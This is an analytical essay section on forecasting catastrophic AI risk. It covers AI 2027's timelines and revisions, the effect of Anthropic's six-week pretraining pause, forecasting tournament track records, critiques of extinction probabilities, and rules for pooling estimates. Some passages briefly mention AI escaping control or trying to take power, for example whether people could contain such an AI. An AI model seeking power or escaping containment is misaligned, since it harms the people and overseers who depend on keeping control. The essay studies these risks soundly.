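The 65% depends on how the results are averaged. The mean for individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. The measured pace also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. AI's progress on METR's programming tasks was at 104% of the pace of a central run of the original model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

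Lifland and Kokotajlo convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timings by that pace. In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

This method works only if events follow the same course as the story, though at a different speed. In August 2026, the group raised its estimate of the pace of events to between 70% and 90% of the story's, but judged the chapter on mid-2026 to be "more of a miss". In that chapter, China's leaders begin merging the country's AI projects and direct most new chips to them.

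The same weakness appeared in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that the scenario's technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones didn't. That is a serious limitation for a story whose ending depends on a committee's decision. The authors' grades are good evidence that they understand trends in AI, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how governments will react.

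### Dates that moved both ways

2027 was the authors' single most likely year for the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Their medians were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still expect AGI to arrive after it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians:

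| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Then the dates began to move earlier. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and clarified that they now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they no longer include a guess about whether governments will intervene.

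The largest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expected AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

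Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of so much acceleration by November below 4%. For one of the new forecasts, the group kept the model and selected the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. In the median selected run, AI replaces the research staff in February 2027. But if the model was wrong about why progress would accelerate, selecting its most extreme runs won't correct the error. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

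The main objection in Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR measured progress in automating AI research, while many sceptics doubt the next step, in which AI surpasses experts in other fields. They argue that AI will still need data from those fields, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

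Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and this group is unusually open about its changes. Still, the dates it forecast moved years later and then years earlier within 19 months, so a government would be unwise to adopt a policy that works only if one of these dates is right.

### A plan in the form of a story

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the US and China strike a verifiable deal to prevent runaway self-improvement by AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

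According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the delay would come from slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The extra decade is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to distribute the benefits. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls the plan a "wish list". *First look* also notes that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

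This story proposes a plan, which can be good advice even if governments are unlikely to take it, so checking whether events follow the story would be a poor test. Critics can more usefully ask whether the deal would hold if both countries signed it, for example whether inspectors could find a secret data centre. The plan's starting point may already be too optimistic, since the group's November forecasts leave less time to negotiate than a 2030 deadline would.

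### What a six-week delay buys

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his statement, reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

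The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, according to the group's model, the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. It is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

Lifland also used the model to assess waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model for AI research:

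| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for the industry | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume that the waiting period applies throughout the rapid advance to superintelligence, so they aren't directly comparable with a single six-week pause. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Rerunning the model checks the calculation but not the model's assumptions.

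A model that predicts dates badly can still be useful for comparing policies. If it predicts superintelligence a year too early both with and without the pause, the error largely cancels when you subtract one date from the other. An error about how much progress depends on pretraining wouldn't cancel, because the pause changes pretraining.

Amodei and Lifland were also measuring different things. A six-week pause may use up much of Anthropic's lead over a rival even if it barely delays dangerous AI. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't show whether the company used the time well. Lifland's group wants a much longer, international slowdown, so it has a reason to point out how little this pause achieves. But he seems right that the pause does little to postpone dangerous AI, as long as research elsewhere in the company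 continues.

### Several futures and no probabilities

Governments usually write a different kind of scenario. Around the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science set out five possible futures for 2030, without giving any of them a probability. In one, highly capable AI behaves unpredictably. In others, AI disrupts the workforce, misuse creates a "Wild West", or society is on a "knife edge" as AI becomes very powerful. In the last, AI disappoints.

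Its analysts began with five uncertainties: what AI can do, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Even two possibilities for each would give 32 combinations, so they had to choose a few that were plausible and usefully different. More recently, CFG, a European foresight group, began its own AI scenarios in a similarly systematic way, then revised them with outside experts and sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

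A set of scenarios suits an official who needs a policy that works in more than one future. A large retraining programme might be essential if AI disrupts the workforce and a waste of money if AI disappoints, while better security at AI companies could be worthwhile in both cases. But the official can't tell from the set how much to spend on each possibility, and may treat them all as equally likely. The set is also hard to prove wrong, because it includes no prediction of which future will happen.

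A single detailed scenario is better for rehearsing a crisis or finding the point at which a missing safeguard would matter. It is also riskier to publish, because readers can compare its dates with what actually happens. Officials weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it might prevent will still need a probability from another source.

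## Checking forecasts whose outcome is decades away

Nobody can fully score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 until that year, and nobody will be alive to score it if extinction happens. A minister who has to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% needs another way to judge which group is more credible. Researchers have tried several, and the most obvious is to check how the same people did on questions that have already resolved.

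### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
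|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress, but the experts gave higher probabilities to the results that occurred. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' shows roughly how strongly that result favours the experts. The ratios run from 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to only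 one test, the evidence favours the experts by between two and four to one.

The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but here that made their forecasts less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

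Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that simple rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. These rules are no help in forecasting extinction, because a prediction of no change would be correct every year until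 extinction happened.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Track records from the tournament can't yet settle the dispute about AI risk. They don't show that the most accurate participants thought the danger was smaller, so sceptics can't claim this. Worried experts can cite the results on AI progress, but predicting test scores is different from predicting a loss of control. Most sceptics in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI, so faster progress needn't change their view of what happens once it exists.

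It would be a mistake to conclude that skill at short-term forecasting is irrelevant to long-term forecasting. The tournament measured skill with only 38 questions, and luck affects a score based on so few. If $R$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, then

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{R}.$$

If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.3, and true skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in measured skill, the observed correlation would be 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that a study of 169 people could distinguish from zero. The participants were also a select group, and the effects of skill are harder to see among people who all have a fair amount of it.

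A strong correlation wouldn't have settled the question either. If the best short-term forecasters all gave low estimates of AI risk, they might be right, or they might all tend to expect the world to stay the same, which is the right expectation for most short-term questions.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91). A question like this can therefore provide strong evidence about which group forecasts better only if the unlikely event happens.

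### How forecasts have changed since

The institute's LEAP surveys show how people revise their forecasts. In wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026), panelists again answered a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

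Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The median expert also expected AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the expert forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

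One of the wave's forecasts began to look too low before the survey closed. Panelists predicted the length of the longest programming task that AI would be able to do with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do it. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made about five-sixths of the predicted advance with more than seven months left in the year.

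Repeated surveys can help show, before 2040, whether forecasters are using evidence well. Those who are should sometimes revise upward and sometimes downward. A single upward revision doesn't indicate a mistake, but if a panel's average rises in survey after survey, its members are probably adjusting too slowly to new evidence.

### Other scores, from 2016 to 2026

In a 2016 survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what had happened by the time ChatGPT appeared, and judged the overall pace they expected to be "just right".

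A more recent test is a survey of 421 people about AI progress during 2025. Most were recruits from a newsletter and social media, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the results:

| | Median forecast | Result |
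|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were mostly close on test scores but much less accurate about AI's effects on the world, which is worrying because risk forecasts depend more on effects than on test scores. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. As in the tournament, the camps were about equally accurate. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as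 people who expected it later.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. The author of such a review chooses which forecasts to include after seeing the results, which is a weakness of the method.

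In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander counts this forecast among those that proved too low.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had included a similar question with a longer deadline. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years works out to about 6% a year, so these experts didn't obviously think a solution in 2026 was more likely than the forecasters who said 5% did. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so this one wouldn't mean much if it were the only surprise.

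Since 2022, though, when superforecasters have been wrong about AI's abilities, they have mostly expected them too late. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Its authors Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that actual progress has been 65% to 75% as fast as in their scenario. Still, a policymaker has good reason to expect new abilities earlier than superforecasters do.

It is less clear how much this should raise the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would be about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 gives 1.9%. This probably overcorrects, since they presumably expected faster progress than in the slow scenario. Even 1.9% is below the AI experts' 3%.

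### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones and get better at it, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they object to governments relying on probabilities of extinction. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for evidence. They consider three kinds of answer a forecaster could give.

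Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, meaning no set of similar past events on which a forecaster could base an estimate. Even a good set of past cases may not be enough. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the trend has to be extended over another seven. If the trend line curves down very slightly, the estimate is at least a thousand times lower.

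A forecaster could also reason from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out what the man is looking for and how many places are left to search. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of how companies and governments will behave as AI becomes more powerful. Modellers can multiply probabilities for each step, as Carlsmith did, but doing so does not supply the theory.

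Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, the last possible reason to trust a forecaster, cannot show skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a number below 1%. F is clearly better, but they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of F getting the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

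They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, especially if the policy is burdensome and affects some people more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Companies and researchers who lose access could fairly ask why, and "a panel's median was 3%" is a poor answer if the panelists can't explain how they arrived at the number.

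In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) makes the related complaint that charts and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compares these predictions with forecasts from the 1970s, including Paul Ehrlich's prediction that the world would run out of food in that decade. The comparison is a useful warning about putting numbers on exponential growth. But it also places forecasts of AI catastrophe in a reference class of failed prophecies, and someone else could choose a class of warnings that proved right.

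### How well the argument holds up

The trillion forecasts are a result of how Narayanan and Kapoor set up the comparison. F and G predict *different* events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so luck on ordinary questions hides the tiny difference between them. If they predict the same events, that luck cancels out, because they give identical answers whenever the true probability is at least 1%. When the true probability $p$ is lower, F's expected advantage is

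$$(0.01 - p)^2.$$

This is still small, but so is the remaining effect of luck. Under their other assumptions, about 800 questions on events with probabilities below 1% would give F a 95% chance of scoring better. If only one question in a hundred is about such an event, about 80,000 questions would be needed in total.

A calibration test could check a forecaster's low probabilities with a few hundred events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is only about 5% by the forecaster's own numbers ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The events could be floods, bank failures and coups. Telling a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take about 30,000 events, which is much less practical.

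People can detect some exaggeration of small risks. The harder problem is reference classes, because a person who has learned not to exaggerate the risk of floods may still exaggerate or underestimate the risk from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that calibration on short, precise questions needn't carry over to long-term, vague ones, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill compared with knowledge of AI.

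Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that numbers make people accountable. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, which makes the claim hard to prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor use that word themselves when they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, without saying by how much. A number would make it easier to see what they mean and whether they later change their minds. For a forecast about 2100, however, this accountability is limited, because a number can expose contradictions and unexplained revisions but not errors.

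Another reply is that governments already act on judgments about events with little or no precedent. The US plans for a war over Taiwan and for attacks like those of September 11 without waiting for planners to agree on the probability. This is a good answer to the claim that AI risk must be measurable before governments prepare for it, but a weaker defence of probability estimates, because military planners often don't use them. They ask whether an event is plausible, how bad it would be, and whether anyone is ready.

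The most serious reply, which several readers made in comments on the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this and argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, who have to justify their high estimates, while opponents of restrictions don't have to justify low ones.

That seems right for a ban on AI development, but much less so for light requirements such as reporting accidents, since by their own reasoning more burdensome policies need more justification. The burden of justification can also shift to a government that relies on a low estimate of risk, for example by promising to protect AI companies from lawsuits over large disasters. The people exposed to that risk could then demand an explanation.

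Their argument is therefore strongest when an official presents one group's median estimate as sufficient reason for a costly rule. The estimates are still evidence that many informed people consider the risk too large to dismiss, and the reasons behind them can suggest things worth measuring.

### Checking for contradictions

Forecasts can fail a consistency test before any event happens. A person's probability of extinction by 2050 shouldn't be higher than their probability of extinction by 2100, and their probability of extinction from AI shouldn't be higher than their probability of extinction from all causes. A forecast also shouldn't depend much on the wording of the question. AI researchers did badly on this test when their forecasts of when AI could do every "task" and every "occupation" were 69 years apart, although different people answered each version and the two questions weren't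 quite equivalent.

The most extreme failure was among the college graduates, whose median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 2% in the percentage format and 1 in 30 million in the "1 in X" format. These medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so, as titotal points out, at least one must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

titotal suggests that modesty may explain some high answers. Imagine asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, and says 5%. Geologists' estimates imply about 0.007%, so his caution has made him wrong by a factor of about 700. Researchers could include questions like this in surveys about AI to find out who tends to do it. Passing would be a modest achievement, however. Someone can give perfectly consistent answers,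 know a lot about volcanoes and still be badly wrong about AI.

### Predicting other people's answers

Researchers can score forecasts against other forecasts when they can't score them against events. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed for existential risks in 2022, organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams. Each team tries to predict the other's median answer, and finds out within days how well it did.

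Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward honest effort. If you can't communicate with the other team but know that its members are careful, your best guess at their answer is the one you would reach by thinking carefully yourself. The organisers have to prevent collusion and discourage teams from agreeing on an easy answer, such as 50% for everything. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts about as good as those from ordinary scoring.

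Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method would work for AI extinction. More effort may not make forecasts more accurate if there is little evidence to find, and forecasters can now look up the tournament's published medians and adjust them slightly instead of thinking the question through. The teams would then agree more closely without learning anything. Using new questions with no published answers would reduce this copying but would not make up for a lack of evidence.

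Karger and colleagues wanted people to treat the method as a "silver standard" and to trust it only where it reduced noise or bias or predicted real events. They suggested asking forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's answer, so that researchers could later check whether people who were good at one were also good at the other. That check is possible for events in 2030, but for 2100 it again depends on skill carrying over from shorter-range questions.

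### Early signs and replayed worlds

The same paper recommends looking for groups of early warning signs that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another, so that each adds new information. The tournament's four AI results met neither criterion well, since they largely measured the same thing and gave little evidence about whether people would keep control of AI. Questions that the two sides choose together as cruxes are more relevant, but even the best ones from the 2023 adversarial collaboration would barely narrow the disagreement.

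Researchers can also test forecasts in a simulated world that they can run more than once. Policymakers usually want to know how a decision would change what happens, such as how much a new safety law would reduce the risk. Real events can't fully test such a forecast, because we can observe what happens with the law or without it, but never both. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to get around this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change only one decision, and play on many times to see how the range of outcomes shifts.

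The institute is using the game to test AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, it tested them on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. If they also struggle to predict the effect of one decision in a game with fixed rules, there will be little reason to trust their forecasts of how a law would change the risk of extinction.

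## Combining estimates and presenting them to decision-makers

Before US forces raided a house in Pakistan in 2011 to look for Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director thought there was a 60% chance that bin Laden was there, while other analysts settled on 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), a US public radio report. When estimates are this close to one another and to 50%, any sensible way of averaging them gives about the same answer.

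Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely, so the method of pooling them matters a great deal. Suppose a minister's five advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. An official could correctly report their average as 15% (the mean), 5% (the median) or 4% (the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability).

### Three pooling rules

The *mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people:

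$$p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

For the five advisers, it is 15.2%. The *median* is the middle estimate when they are in order, which is 5%.

To get the *geometric mean of odds*, you first convert each probability to odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. You then multiply the odds together, take the $n$th root, and convert the result back to a probability:

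$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

The advisers' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 4.0%. (Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would give 3.5% for catastrophe and 82.2% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.)

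The rules also respond differently when one adviser takes a more extreme view:

| Rule | Original estimates | The lowest estimate becomes one in a million | The highest estimate becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The mean is the right choice, and the figure to use in calculating expected losses, if you think one adviser has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that adviser. But a single high estimate can dominate it. The adviser who said 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 15.2 percentage points, while dividing the lowest estimate by a thousand would hardly change the mean.

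Nobody can move the median far by exaggerating, which is useful if advisers might be trying to influence the result. But the median can hide a large minority. If three advisers say 0.1% and two say 50%, the median is 0.1%, and a minister shown only the median would not learn that two of the five think a catastrophe is as likely as not.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the advisers have all looked at similar evidence and each has judged it with some error. It also has a convenient property called external Bayesianity, which means that if everyone agrees on how strong a new piece of evidence is, pooling the estimates before updating on it gives the same result as pooling them afterward.

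Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten. Their estimates rise to about 9% and 91%, with an arithmetic mean of 50%. Taking the arithmetic mean first and then updating it gives 77%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order.

Averaging log-odds has a good record on short-term questions. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, include a weighted version, which gives some people's estimates more weight, among the methods that draw out the wisdom of crowds. The Good Judgment Project, the team that identified the first superforecasters, won a US intelligence tournament by giving more weight to people with better records and then *extremizing* the result, or pushing it away from 50%. The rationale is that each forecaster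 knows only part of the evidence, so a group that shared everything would be more confident.

Doing the same with forecasts of AI catastrophe would be risky. Raising the advisers' pooled odds to the power of 1.5, for instance, would cut 4.0% to 0.9%. The project could check its adjustments against hundreds of outcomes, but nobody can check whether this adjustment makes a forecast for 2100 better or worse.

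No rule for combining estimates is best for every purpose. An official with five estimates can list them all. A summary of several hundred should include at least the mean, the median and some indication of the spread. It should also state which rule produced each combined figure, because the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was about three times the median for the same question.

### How 18.7% became 1.6%

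*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's essay contest about AI, gives 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. The fund, a grant-maker, had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. The essay's estimate is this low mostly because of its choice of pooling rule.

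The essay's data came from 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's, such as whether it would be hard to build AI that pursues the intended goals. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

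The author then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplies the answers together, so each result combines the views of several people. It repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

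A smaller example shows why so many results are low. Imagine a catastrophe with two steps, and suppose half of the respondents give each step a 10% chance and half give it 90%. The average answer is 50% for each step, and the product of the averages is 25%. Random picks produce four equally likely results:

| | Second step: 10% | Second step: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **First step: 10%** | 1% | 9% |
| **First step: 90%** | 9% | 81% |

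Three of the four results are below 10%, because a single low answer makes the product low however high the other answers are. Their mean is still 25%, and the combined result falls to 12.5% only if you use the geometric mean of odds instead. Similarly, the mean of the essay's simulations should be close to 18.7%, and the author puts it at "perhaps around 15%". So the simulations show that opinion is lopsided, but most of the drop to 1.6% comes from how the author averaged the results.

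Readers objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for decisions. Suppose a house has a 50% chance of burning down this year if a careless electrician wired it and a 1% chance otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance of a fire is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%. An insurer that set its prices using the lower figure would lose money.

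In a similar example, the author argued that the owner of such a house should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. The essay likewise recommends putting more effort into finding out whether the risk from AI is low or high, since the right policies would differ. This is good advice whichever average one prefers. The essay suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI trying to take power, the main disagreement between the self-described experts and everyone else.

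The essay's conclusion that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3% depends on treating random mixtures of people's answers as possible worlds. Possible worlds can differ in whether an electrician did the wiring, but an AI researcher who says 10% may simply have misjudged the evidence.

The simulations also assume that a person's answer to one step is independent of their answer to the next. The author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if this is false. In the two-step example, if the same people gave the low answers to both steps, the only results would be 1% and 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%.

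Even if the 1.6% estimate were right, it would not be reassuring. The author, who has a background in health economics, would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the procedure carried a 1.6% chance of death.

### Belief and Plausibility

An adviser who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

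Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have a star, and the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Someone who has to give a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

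Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from them:

$$\text{Belief} = C \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N \qquad \text{Probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Two experts can therefore give the same probability of catastrophe for very different reasons:

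| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert who gives the upper triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is three to one against a catastrophe. An expert who gives the lower triplet also thinks the evidence is three to one against, but has hardly any of it and can rule out almost nothing. A minister might respond to the upper triplet by paying for safeguards, and to the lower one by paying for research first.

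Groups that give very different probabilities can also have the same Belief. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%. Lohn points out that both could have had a Belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics had a lot of evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group had very little evidence of any kind. He doesn't think this happened, since the groups gave different arguments for and against catastrophe, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

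He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Limits of the method

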